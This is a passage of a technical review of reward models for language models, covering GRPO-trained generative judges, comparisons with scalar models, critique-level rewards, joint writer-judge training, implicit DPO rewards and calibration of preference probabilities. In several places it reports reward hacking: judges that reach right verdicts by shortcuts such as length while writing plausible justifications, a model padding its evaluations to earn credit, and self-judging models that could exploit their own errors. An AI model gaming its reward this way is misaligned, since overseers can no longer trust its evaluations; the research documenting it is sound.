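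*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written by overlapping teams, give enough detail to follow a single training step. Both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

Take a pair whose label is A. The model writes eight evaluations of it, each with its own critique and verdict. Suppose five end in A and three in B. The five correct evaluations get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

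$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}.$$

Each correct evaluation gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make every token in the correct evaluations more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. Every token in a critique gets the same advantage, even in sentences that had nothing to do with the verdict.

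If all eight verdicts on a pair are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that pair. Both teams therefore ran their models eight times on each candidate pair beforehand and kept only pairs with two to six correct verdicts. They then sampled 5,000 of these pairs for reinforcement learning.

This procedure does not reward the model for calibrated probabilities. Once the model has written "A", it receives the same reward whether it gave that token a probability of 55% or 99%, whereas a Bradley–Terry model's loss would differ between the two cases.

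Filtering the training data may add to the problem. Both teams had a large language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, evaluate about 109,000 preference pairs and kept only those where its choice matched the label. This removes labelling mistakes, but it probably also removes many pairs on which reasonable people disagree. The reward model is then trained on few pairs where preferences split 60–40.

DeepSeek-GRM, the model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), handles single answers, pairs and larger sets in the same text format. For each input, it writes principles for judging the answers, critiques the answers using those principles and scores each one. Its training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, teaches it to write the principles. At test time, it samples many sets of principles and critiques in parallel and combines the scores by voting. Adding a second,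 "meta" reward model improves on plain voting.

The paper finds that drawing more samples from a 27-billion-parameter model can improve judging performance more than training a bigger model, in comparisons that extend to 671 billion parameters. More samples can help a vote pick the right winner more often without making its vote shares good probabilities.

### Scalar and generative models trained on the same data

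NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* allows a closer comparison of scalar and generative models. Wang and colleagues collected over 40,000 preference pairs, labeled by people who included scientists, programmers and speakers of 13 languages other than English. They trained both kinds of reward model on these pairs and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench pairs good answers with subtly wrong ones and varies their length and formatting, so that style doesn't reveal the better answer. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct from incorrect answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

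The scalar models use a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss. The generative models follow DeepSeek-GRM in training with GRPO, but use a graded reward. For each pair, the model writes a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). The reward is minus the sum of the absolute differences between these three numbers and the annotators' numbers. If the model writes scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 2, and the annotators gave 4, 2 and 1, the reward is −(0 + 1 + 1) = −2. Breaking the required format subtracts 100 from the reward.

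A graded reward doesn't necessarily teach a model to express doubt. Suppose that, for some kind of pair, the right ranking is 2 in 70% of cases and 5 in the other 30%. Always writing 2 gives an expected distance of 0.9 from the right ranking, while hedging with a 3 gives 1.3. The model does best under this reward by writing the median ranking, which doesn't show that 5 is right 30% of the time.

The best scalar models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best generative models reached 84.2% and 75.1% with one evaluation per pair, and 85.5% and 78.6% when the researchers averaged scores from 32 evaluations per pair. These figures are for whichever model of each kind scored highest on each benchmark. When both kinds train on the same subset of the data, the generative model scores 1.8 to 4.2 points higher on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, its score ranges from 0.3 points lower to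 6.2 points higher than the scalar model's.

Nearly all of the RM-Bench gain comes from mathematics and code. With the multilingual data, for example, the generative model scored 91.9% on mathematics against the scalar model's 82.4%, and 74.7% on code against 66.8%. On chat, the generative model scored 77.2%, nine points below the scalar model. The two were level on chat with the full data set, and the scalar model was slightly ahead with the English data. With the multilingual data, the scalar model also scored higher (80.0% against 75.1%) on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

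These comparisons have a serious confound, because the two kinds of model have different starting points. The scalar models start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tried the same starting point for a generative model, and it failed. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model derived from the first one with additional training on reasoning tasks. With the full data set, the results were:

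| Starting model | Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Scalar | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Generative | 72.5% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | Generative | 82.7% | 75.1% |

When both were built from the same starting model, the generative reward model scored 6 points lower than the scalar one on RM-Bench and 15.5 points lower on JudgeBench, where it barely beat guessing. The results don't include a scalar reward model built on Nemotron-Super-49B, so we can't tell how much of the 49B generative model's success comes from writing critiques and how much comes from a starting model that was already better at mathematics.

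Despite this failure, a model may not always need reasoning training before it can learn to write useful critiques. Mahan and colleagues' STaR-DPO started from an ordinary chat model and improved a good deal, although with a different training method and easier tests.

The generative model also takes much more compute to train and run. Training on the full data set took 30 hours for the scalar model and 3,264 hours for the generative one, on a node of eight H100 processors. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single judgement from the generative model takes more than 100 times as much compute as one from the scalar model, even without voting. They consider generative models much less practical for reinforcement learning on other language models, and used scalar ones for that part of their study.

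The comparison between the two kinds of model uses accuracy alone. Each pair had three to five annotators, so the annotations could have supported a test against vote shares, but the published labels leave out much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues average only the three ratings that agree most. If four annotators rate a pair −2, 1, 1 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the −2 is dropped and the label becomes a slight preference for the second, with no sign that one annotator in four preferred the first. They also exclude pairs with large remaining disagreement and leave ties out of reward-model training.

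### Rewarding the steps of the evaluation

A reward model can reach the right verdict even when its critique is bad. If it picks the longer answer because longer answers often win, it can still write a plausible justification, and a reward based only on whether the verdict is correct will reinforce both the shortcut and the justification. Chen and colleagues test for this problem in two papers and propose a different remedy in each.

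STEP-GRM, the method in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trains a reward model to list criteria, decide which answer wins on each (or call a tie) and then give an overall verdict. A separate 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't change during training, judges the answers on one criterion at a time without access to the overall verdict, and the reward model earns credit for agreeing with it. For example, if the reward model correctly picks answer A and favours A on all five of its criteria, but the separate model agrees on only two, the reward model gets 1 for the verdict, 0.4 for the criteria and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Training also uses reference lists of criteria to teach the reward model which criteria to use.

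The researchers compared STEP-GRM with a reward based only on whether the verdict was right, using human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. The verdict-only reward raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the judgements on individual criteria that were supposed to justify the verdict became less accurate, falling from 58.6% to 54.3% correct. STEP-GRM raised both measures, to 76.7% and 65.8% respectively.

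RightDiff trains a reward model to list the differences between two answers, separate those that matter from superficial ones such as length, base its criteria on the ones that matter, and then give a verdict. During training, another language model compares the list with reference evidence and gives it an alignment score between 0 and 1. The reward is the alignment score if the verdict is right and zero if it is wrong, so two correct evaluations can earn different rewards. The researchers capped how many claims could earn credit because the model otherwise padded its evaluations, listing 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

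Chen and colleagues also found that a right-or-wrong reward made the critiques worse. On pairs from HelpSteer3, it raised accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.1%, while the share of correct verdicts without adequate supporting evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. RightDiff lowered that share to 4.6% and reached 77.7% accuracy.

A right-or-wrong reward had opposite effects on RM-Bench accuracy in the two papers. It raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% in the STEP-GRM experiments, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% in the RightDiff experiments, which used an 8-billion-parameter model. The training formats also differed, so the cause isn't clear, but the reward's effect on accuracy is evidently small and inconsistent.

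Part of the measured improvement in critique quality may be closer agreement with Qwen's way of describing an evaluation. Qwen models wrote the training evaluations, converted the human feedback into reference evidence and were trained as the reward models. The verdict accuracies don't have this problem, since they use the original preference labels.

Both papers also tested their reward models by using them to choose training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting language models averaged 48.8% (STEP-GRM) and 48.7% (RightDiff) on three win-rate measures, compared with 47.1% for one trained with a scalar reward model. Neither paper's main results include calibration, and better critiques don't guarantee it. A critique can identify the right differences between two responses while the model's prediction of which one people will prefer is still overconfident.

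### The mixed evidence on accuracy

The evidence for a general accuracy gain depends heavily on the benchmark. The scores below come from the two papers by Chen and colleagues, who took the J1 figures from the original work.

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | Scalar | 27 billion | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| ArmoRM | Scalar | 8 billion | 90.4% | 67.7% |
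| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5) | Generative | 7 billion | 85.2% | 70.2% |
| J1 | Generative | 8 billion | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| STEP-GRM | Generative | 8 billion | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| RightDiff | Generative | 8 billion | 86.1% | 76.1% |

Both scalar models beat every generative model on RewardBench and lose to all of them on RM-Bench. One plausible reason is that RewardBench contains stylistic cues that help scalar models, while RM-Bench was built to neutralise them. Another is that RM-Bench heavily weights mathematics and code, where working through an answer helps most. Size doesn't explain the reversal, since ArmoRM is no larger than J1.

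Chen and colleagues' claim that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models depends on averaging the two benchmarks and on which models they compared it with. Their table omits the Skywork model, whose average would have been within about half a point of RightDiff's 81.1%. It also omits the scalar models from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The best of these scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, more than six points above RightDiff, though it has almost nine times as many parameters.

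Changing the preference data also improved those scalar models, without any critiques. Starting from the same Llama model each time, Wang and colleagues got 73.6% on RM-Bench with an older data set, Skywork-Preference, and 82.4% with their own multilingual data. That 8.8-point difference is about twice the largest gain they got from replacing a scalar model with a generative one trained on the same HelpSteer3 data.

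## Do generating and scoring interfere when they share one model?

CLoud trains a single network to write critiques and score answers, and fully generative reward models use the same output layer for both. This sharing could cause problems in three ways. The training losses could favor conflicting changes to the shared weights. A model that also writes the answers could be a worse judge of them. A model's own probability of producing an answer, which some methods turn into a reward, could be a poor measure of the answer's quality. Each claim needs its own evidence, and so far only the third has strong support.

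### Two losses on the same weights

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. Write $g_r$ for the gradient of the preference loss, $g_t$ for the gradient of the text loss, $\lambda$ for the weight on the text loss and $\eta$ for the step size. One joint step changes the preference loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_r \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_r\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_r\cdot g_t\right).$$

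The text loss speeds up learning to score when $g_r\cdot g_t$ is positive, meaning the two gradients point in similar directions. If the product is negative, the text loss slows that learning, and a large $\lambda$ can even make the preference loss rise. But the product only describes the effect on pairs in the current training batch. Reward models overfit easily, so a text loss that slows the fit to the training pairs may still improve accuracy on new ones. A better test is to compare accuracy on held-out pairs with and without the text loss.

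Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, treat the conflict mainly as a problem of timing. Several passes over the data, with different critiques of the same answer, help a model learn to write critiques, while reward models often overfit after one pass. Their model, Critic-RM, has a text head and a reward head on one network, like CLoud, but it learns from its own critiques instead of a stronger model's. For each answer, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers drop every pair in which the preferred answer doesn't get the higher average score. Llama then either rates the critiques, so that the best two per answer can go into the training data, or merges them into summaries.

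The loss at training step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

Training lasts two epochs (full passes through the data). In the first, $\lambda$ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, $\lambda$ falls linearly to 0.1 while the weight on the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9.

Accuracy on RewardBench was lower when the weights stayed constant, and also when training began with the preference loss and ended with the critiques. The result for constant weights fits the overfitting argument, because the reward head then trains on every pair twice. The reversed order may have lowered accuracy for another reason. The reward head reads the critiques, so if they keep changing after it has learned to score them, it ends up reading text unlike the text it trained on. CLoud's accuracy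 fell for a similar reason when its head trained on another model's critiques.

These comparisons show that the order of training matters, but not that a network that learns to write is worse at scoring than one that doesn't. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence on that by training several kinds of reward model from the same starting model and preference data. One, SynRM, takes critiques as input but doesn't learn to write them. CrossEval is a benchmark of tasks that often combine several abilities, such as coding and reasoning. All figures use at most one critique per answer.

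| Reward model | Learns to write critiques | RewardBench | CrossEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No | 86.4% | 70.1% |
| SynRM | No | 87.3% | not reported |
| CLoud | Yes | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | Yes | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | Yes | 90.5% | 74.7% |

CLoud is slightly ahead of SynRM, though it would be expected to fall behind if learning to write did much damage to scoring. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two models read critiques from different sources, but it suggests that a large conflict between writing and scoring is unlikely.

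Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM gains 3.7–4.7% over the scalar model, but this is a relative increase, equal to 3.2–4.1 percentage points. For the version with top-rated critiques, over half of the gain comes from the safety category, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%. Some of the gain probably also comes from cleaner data, because dropping the noisy pairs improved a standard reward model that wrote no critiques.

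### Text training as protection against overfitting

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, add a text loss to a reward model that never writes anything when it scores. Their concern is the reward head, which starts with random weights. Early in training, such a head can distort the representations that the language model built up from large amounts of text. Their model, GRM, therefore keeps the language-modelling head during training and combines two losses:

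$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

In the simplest version of GRM, the text loss trains the language-modelling head to make the preferred answer more probable. GRM needs no critiques or extra data, so it is a fairly direct test of whether the text loss and the scoring loss can share a network.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. Unified-Feedback is the source of the training pairs, and the other two columns show accuracy on different kinds of data.

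| Training pairs | Text loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | No | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Yes | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | No | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Yes | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text loss improved accuracy in every column, and the gains were larger with less training data. A larger model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern on RewardBench. With a linear reward head, adding the text loss raised its score from 76.3% to 79.5% when trained on 400,000 pairs and from 68.2% to 78.3% when trained on 40,000. One would expect this pattern if the text loss works by limiting overfitting.

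The original representations do have to change for the model to learn preferences, though. When Yang and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a classification head on 400,000 pairs, accuracy on Unified-Feedback was just 63.8%. The text loss apparently keeps the representations from changing too much.

Whether a text loss helps or hurts scoring also depends on which loss is used. With Gemma-2B, a linear head and 40,000 pairs, the model without a text loss scored 64.5% on RewardBench. Training the language-modelling head to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers lowered the score to 61.7%, while training it on the preferred answers alone raised it to 69.5%.

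### Solving problems and checking solutions

*Generative Verifiers* takes the sharing further, because both jobs use the language-modelling head and the same kind of loss. Zhang and colleagues train a model to judge solutions and to write correct ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}.$$

The model learns to predict "Yes" or "No" on the verification examples, either directly or after writing out a check, and to reproduce a correct solution on the solving examples. Setting $\lambda$ to zero trains the model only to verify, which is the right control for testing whether learning to solve affects verification.

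Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on two string-manipulation tasks (joining the last letters of words, and sorting words) and on school-level mathematics. Adding solutions to the training data improved verification on all of them, whether or not the verifier wrote out its reasoning, but adding too many made it worse.

Learning to write checks also made a model more likely to produce at least one correct solution in several attempts than a model trained only on solutions. The improvement was larger on the string tasks, where a program wrote the training checks, than on mathematics, where a language model wrote them and some contained errors.

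When a jointly trained 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. It solved 56.1% of college mathematics problems when choosing among 32 solutions, compared with 53.0% for a discriminative verifier. These figures combine the effects of joint training, written reasoning and averaging over 32 checks, so they don't measure the effect of joint training alone.

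Mathematics is also a favourable case for sharing one model. Somebody who can solve a problem can check a solution by comparing it with their own, so the two skills overlap a great deal. It is less obvious that practice in writing correct solutions would help a model predict which of two emails people prefer. GRM's results on chat data are more relevant to that kind of judgement, and they also favour a text loss.

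### One model as writer and judge

In ordinary RLHF, one model writes answers and a separate, frozen reward model scores them. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward model may eventually fail to tell good answers from better ones, because the model writing them keeps improving during reinforcement learning while the reward model stays the same. The URPO method uses one model for both roles and trains them together.

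Each training batch contains three kinds of data. For mathematics and similar tasks, the model writes solutions and the training program checks them against known answers. For preference data, the model reads a prompt with several answers and writes a score for each. For open-ended prompts, the model writes a group of answers and then scores them itself, and those scores become the rewards. The same algorithm, GRPO, updates the weights in every case.

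On the preference data, URPO rewards the model for putting the answers in the right order. The reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four answers make six pairs, so if the model orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, the reward is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. With only two answers, the reward is 1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the reward. If the first answer is better, "10, 1" gets the same reward as "6, 5", so the reward doesn't encourage the model to make its score gaps reflect how certain the preference is.

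Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the unified model judged more accurately than the separate generative reward model that Lu and colleagues trained for comparison, scoring 85.15% on RewardBench against 83.55%. It also wrote better answers than a model trained with that reward model, scoring 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and averaging 35.66 against 32.66 on reasoning tasks.

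The 1.6-point gain in judging is small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 85% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of pairs alone. The unified model also learned from reasoning problems and open-ended prompts, and Lu and colleagues stress that reasoning data can improve the model's evaluations. The gain may therefore come from broader training data, which a separate judge could use too. Still, the result is evidence against serious interference between the two roles, which should have made the unified model a less accurate judge.

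However, RewardBench uses answers from other models, while URPO's open-ended training depends on how well the model scores its own. High accuracy on RewardBench therefore can't rule out errors that generation and scoring share. A model that has learned a false claim may write it and then give it a high score, because the same error affects both steps. A separate judge with different weights might catch the error.

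Earlier methods for training a model on its own judgements had a related weakness. In self-rewarding training, as Lu and colleagues describe it, a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, learns to prefer the ones it scored highly, and repeats the process. Later researchers pointed out that the model's judging can fall behind its writing, and training then stops helping. Their remedy, meta-rewarding, has the model also judge its own judgements. Lu and colleagues consider this insufficient because all the feedback still comes from the model, which could learn to exploit its own errors. They include external preference data to prevent that.

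*SPARK* (2025) takes the opposite position. It also uses GRPO to train one model to answer and judge, but without preference labels or an external reward model, and it presents the two abilities as reinforcing each other. It claims to be the first method to unify the two roles within GRPO, although URPO appeared two months earlier. The disagreement over preference labels matters for calibration because a model trained without data on how people's choices divide has no direct way to learn that 70% of people prefer one answer.

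### The reward hidden in an answer's probability

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind STaR-DPO, usually trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that any language model defines an implicit reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability under a reference model, normally the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

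The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, not the probability itself. Suppose training raises the log-probability of answer A from −42 to −40 and lowers that of answer B from −29 to −30. With $\beta = 0.1$, A has a reward of 0.2 and B has a reward of −0.1. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a 57% chance of being preferred, but the model is still about 22,000 times more likely to write B than A.

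Implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than scalar ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using models that had the same starting point, data and Bradley–Terry loss and differed only in how they computed the reward.

One proposed explanation is that implicit reward models judge less accurately because generating correct answers is hard. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer also makes the model more likely to write it. The model might therefore have to learn to produce correct answers before it could recognise them, while a scalar reward model would only need to recognise them.

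Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is very hard in general. They trained reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, to prefer valid routes over invalid ones. On new examples, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the scalar model 98.0%. The language model behind the implicit rewards produced no valid routes when asked to write them, even for networks it had seen in training.

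They also proved that this is possible in general. An implicit reward model can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one by a reward gap of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a gap of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 20. If the original model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the reward model could achieve this gap while writing one at most about 20 times in a trillion. The proof and the experiment show that a model doesn't have to generate well to judge well, but difficult generation could still cause some trouble on less artificial tasks.

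### Why implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the specific tokens in an answer. For their analysis, they assumed that training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal representations fixed. After one step on a training pair, the scalar reward of a new answer changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}}\cdot(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}),$$

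where each $h$ is the network's representation of a prompt with an answer. If the new answer has a similar meaning to the chosen one, its representation will usually be similar too, so its reward rises even if it uses different words.

Implicit rewards behave differently because the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the total for the others. If the chosen answer begins with "Yes", training makes "Yes" more likely at that position and can make "Certainly" less likely, even though it would have meant much the same. Training on a good answer can therefore reduce the reward of a paraphrase.

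In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained scalar and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases of those answers, the scalar models stayed at 100%, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong answers when the wording changed.

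The effect was smaller on ordinary preference data. The table shows average accuracy for reward models built on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same kind of pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
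| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out maths pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Scalar models handled new wording better, but implicit models trained on chat scored almost ten points higher on mathematics and code, for reasons Razin and colleagues leave open. An answer's change in probability is therefore not a poor measure of quality everywhere. The gap on RewardBench's mathematics pairs should be read with some caution because those pairs contain a formatting cue.

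The experiments ruled out two other explanations. One was that implicit rewards depend on the network's representation at every token, while scalar rewards use only the one at the last token. But a scalar model trained on all the intermediate representations didn't have the same weakness. The other was the reference model in the implicit reward, but removing it didn't fix the problem.

Razin and colleagues also examined generative reward models that are asked whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about scalar models also held for these models. The weakness comes from using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, which depend on its exact phrasing, rather than from scoring through the language-modelling head. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found in *Generative Verifiers* that verifiers using a "Yes" token outperformed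 verifiers trained with DPO on reasoning problems.

### What is known about calibration

The clearest harm to accuracy comes from judging answers by their implicit rewards when the wording changes. Training a model to write and score together can also reduce accuracy if the text loss is badly chosen or there is too much solution data. But well-chosen text training usually improved scoring, and in URPO, giving one model both roles didn't make it a worse judge.

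None of this shows what happens to calibration. The main results for Critic-RM, GRM, *Generative Verifiers* and URPO are accuracies, win rates and measures of how good the selected or generated answers are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated uncertainty might explain why their verifiers generalise well. Yang and colleagues included label smoothing, a training method that penalises overconfident predictions, in their comparisons, but evaluated it by accuracy. With 400,000 pairs, it lowered accuracy on Unified-Feedback from 72.1% to 71.5%, which could still be worthwhile if the probabilities became much more reliable.

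Razin and colleagues say that they mainly measured accuracy. They also found that scalar models leave larger gaps between the rewards of two answers, but they divided each gap by the standard deviation of that model's rewards to compare models with different scales. This removes the scale, which calibration depends on.

For implicit reward models, the constant $\beta$ is part of that scale. Doubling $\beta$ after training has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 0.5$. In the example with answers A and B, A's probability would rise from 57% to 65%, with no change in accuracy.

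Critic-RM's training schedule could matter more for calibration than for accuracy. Postponing the preference loss until the last epoch should limit the overfitting that makes a reward model's mistakes more confident. Critic-RM outputs continuous rewards, so the Bradley–Terry formula could convert them into probabilities to test this directly. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the user asks about a difficult decision, and the rejected answer describes solving a software problem instead. The scalar model gave the preferred answer 0.27 and the rejected one 0.56, while Critic-RM gave them 0.97 and 0.07. If these are unscaled rewards, the preferred answer's probability is 43% under the scalar model and 71% under Critic-RM. Determining whether 71% was the right amount of confidence would take many such pairs.

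## Why does written reasoning make preference probabilities extreme?

A reward model that reasons before its verdict can produce probabilities close to 0 or 1 for two separate reasons. The first, the commitment effect, comes from how researchers usually read the probability. They take it from the verdict token after a single critique, and by then the model has already chosen a response. The second, the training effect, arises because a reward based only on whether the verdict is correct encourages certainty. Averaging over many critiques can remove the commitment effect but not the training effect. The collapse that Wang and colleagues describe in *RRC* could come from either.

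### A critique commits to one side

If a critique ends by stating that answer B ignores half the question and answer A is clearly better, the model is almost certain to predict the letter A next, even if the critique is bad.

The model's uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it now sits in the choice of critique. Over all the critiques $c$ that the model might write, its overall probability of choosing A is

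$$P(\text{A}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{A}\mid c).$$

The averaged probability estimates this whole sum, while the single-critique probability reflects only one critique.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. The model writes a critique favouring A 70% of the time and then gives A a probability of 0.99. The other 30% of its critiques favour B and leave A with 0.01. The averaged probability is

$$0.7\times 0.99 + 0.3\times 0.01 = 0.696,$$

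which is almost exactly right. Scored against the choice of one randomly drawn person, it has an expected Brier score of $0.7\times 0.304^2 + 0.3\times 0.696^2$, or 0.21. No prediction can do noticeably better on this pair, since 0.70 itself scores 0.21.

The single-critique probability does much worse than the averaged probability. After a critique favouring A, the expected Brier score is $0.7\times 0.01^2 + 0.3\times 0.99^2$, about 0.29. After a critique favouring B, it is about 0.69. The average, weighted by how often each critique occurs, is 0.41, well above the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. The log loss is 1.94, compared with 0.61 for the averaged probability. The model is 99% confident in each verdict, but its verdicts match a random person's choice only 58% of the time.

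The gap between the two Brier scores has a simple form. Write $q_c$ for the single-critique probability, $\bar q$ for its average and $Y$ for the person's choice. As long as the critique that the model writes has no connection with which person is asked,

$$E\big[(q_c-Y)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar q-Y)^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}(q_c).$$

In the example this is 0.210 + 0.202 = 0.412, where the extra error of 0.202 equals the variance between critiques. That variance makes up about 95% of the model's total uncertainty about its verdict, $\bar q(1-\bar q) = 0.212$, so a researcher who looks only at the last token misses nearly all of the uncertainty.

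Greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token, hides the variance completely because the model writes the same critique every time. If that critique favours A, the Brier score is 0.29, which is better than 0.41 but worse than always answering 50%.

The averaged probability was right only because the example assumed that critiques favour A as often as people do, which the mechanism does not guarantee. If 95% of the critiques favoured A, the averaged probability would be 0.94 and its expected Brier score 0.27, and sampling more critiques would not improve the score.

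### A right-or-wrong reward pays for certainty

Reinforcement learning on the verdict can cause just this kind of mismatch. Take a group of pairs that the model can't tell apart, and let $p$ be the share of them with the label A. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's verdict is A, counting all the critiques it might write. (The derivation of the log loss earlier used these two letters the other way round.) The model earns 1 if its verdict matches the label, which happens when both are A or both are B:

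$$R(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q.$$

This is a straight line in $q$. If $p$ is above one half, the line slopes upwards and the reward is highest at $q=1$. If $p$ is below one half, the best value is $q=0$. There is no $p$ for which the reward favours a value in between, while log loss is always best at $q=p$. For $p=0.7$:

| Model's probability of A | Expected reward (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) |
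|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | infinite |

A model whose verdicts split in the same proportions as the labels earns an average reward of 0.58, while one that always picks the more common label earns 0.70. Always picking the more common label is sensible if the only goal is to pick winners, but training on this reward teaches the model to give verdicts that no longer reflect uncertainty.

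The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the drift. Let $q_0$ be the starting model's probability of A and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training then maximises

$$J(q) = R(q) - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right].$$

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Setting the derivative to zero gives

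$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}.$$

The penalty therefore only limits how far the log-odds move and doesn't hold the probability at $p$. With $p=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds move by 4. A model that starts at a calibrated 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85, so it ends at 4.85, which is a probability of 0.992.

The next table applies the formula to other pairs, again with a starting model that is perfectly calibrated.

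| Share of labels for A | Trained probability, $\beta = 1$ | Trained probability, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 77% |
| 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 70% | 78% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.996% |

In practice the penalty also covers the critique, but the result is the same. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each complete output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is that output's expected reward. The expected reward is $p$ for every output ending in A and $1-p$ for every output ending in B, regardless of the critique. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of $e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$, about 55 in the example.

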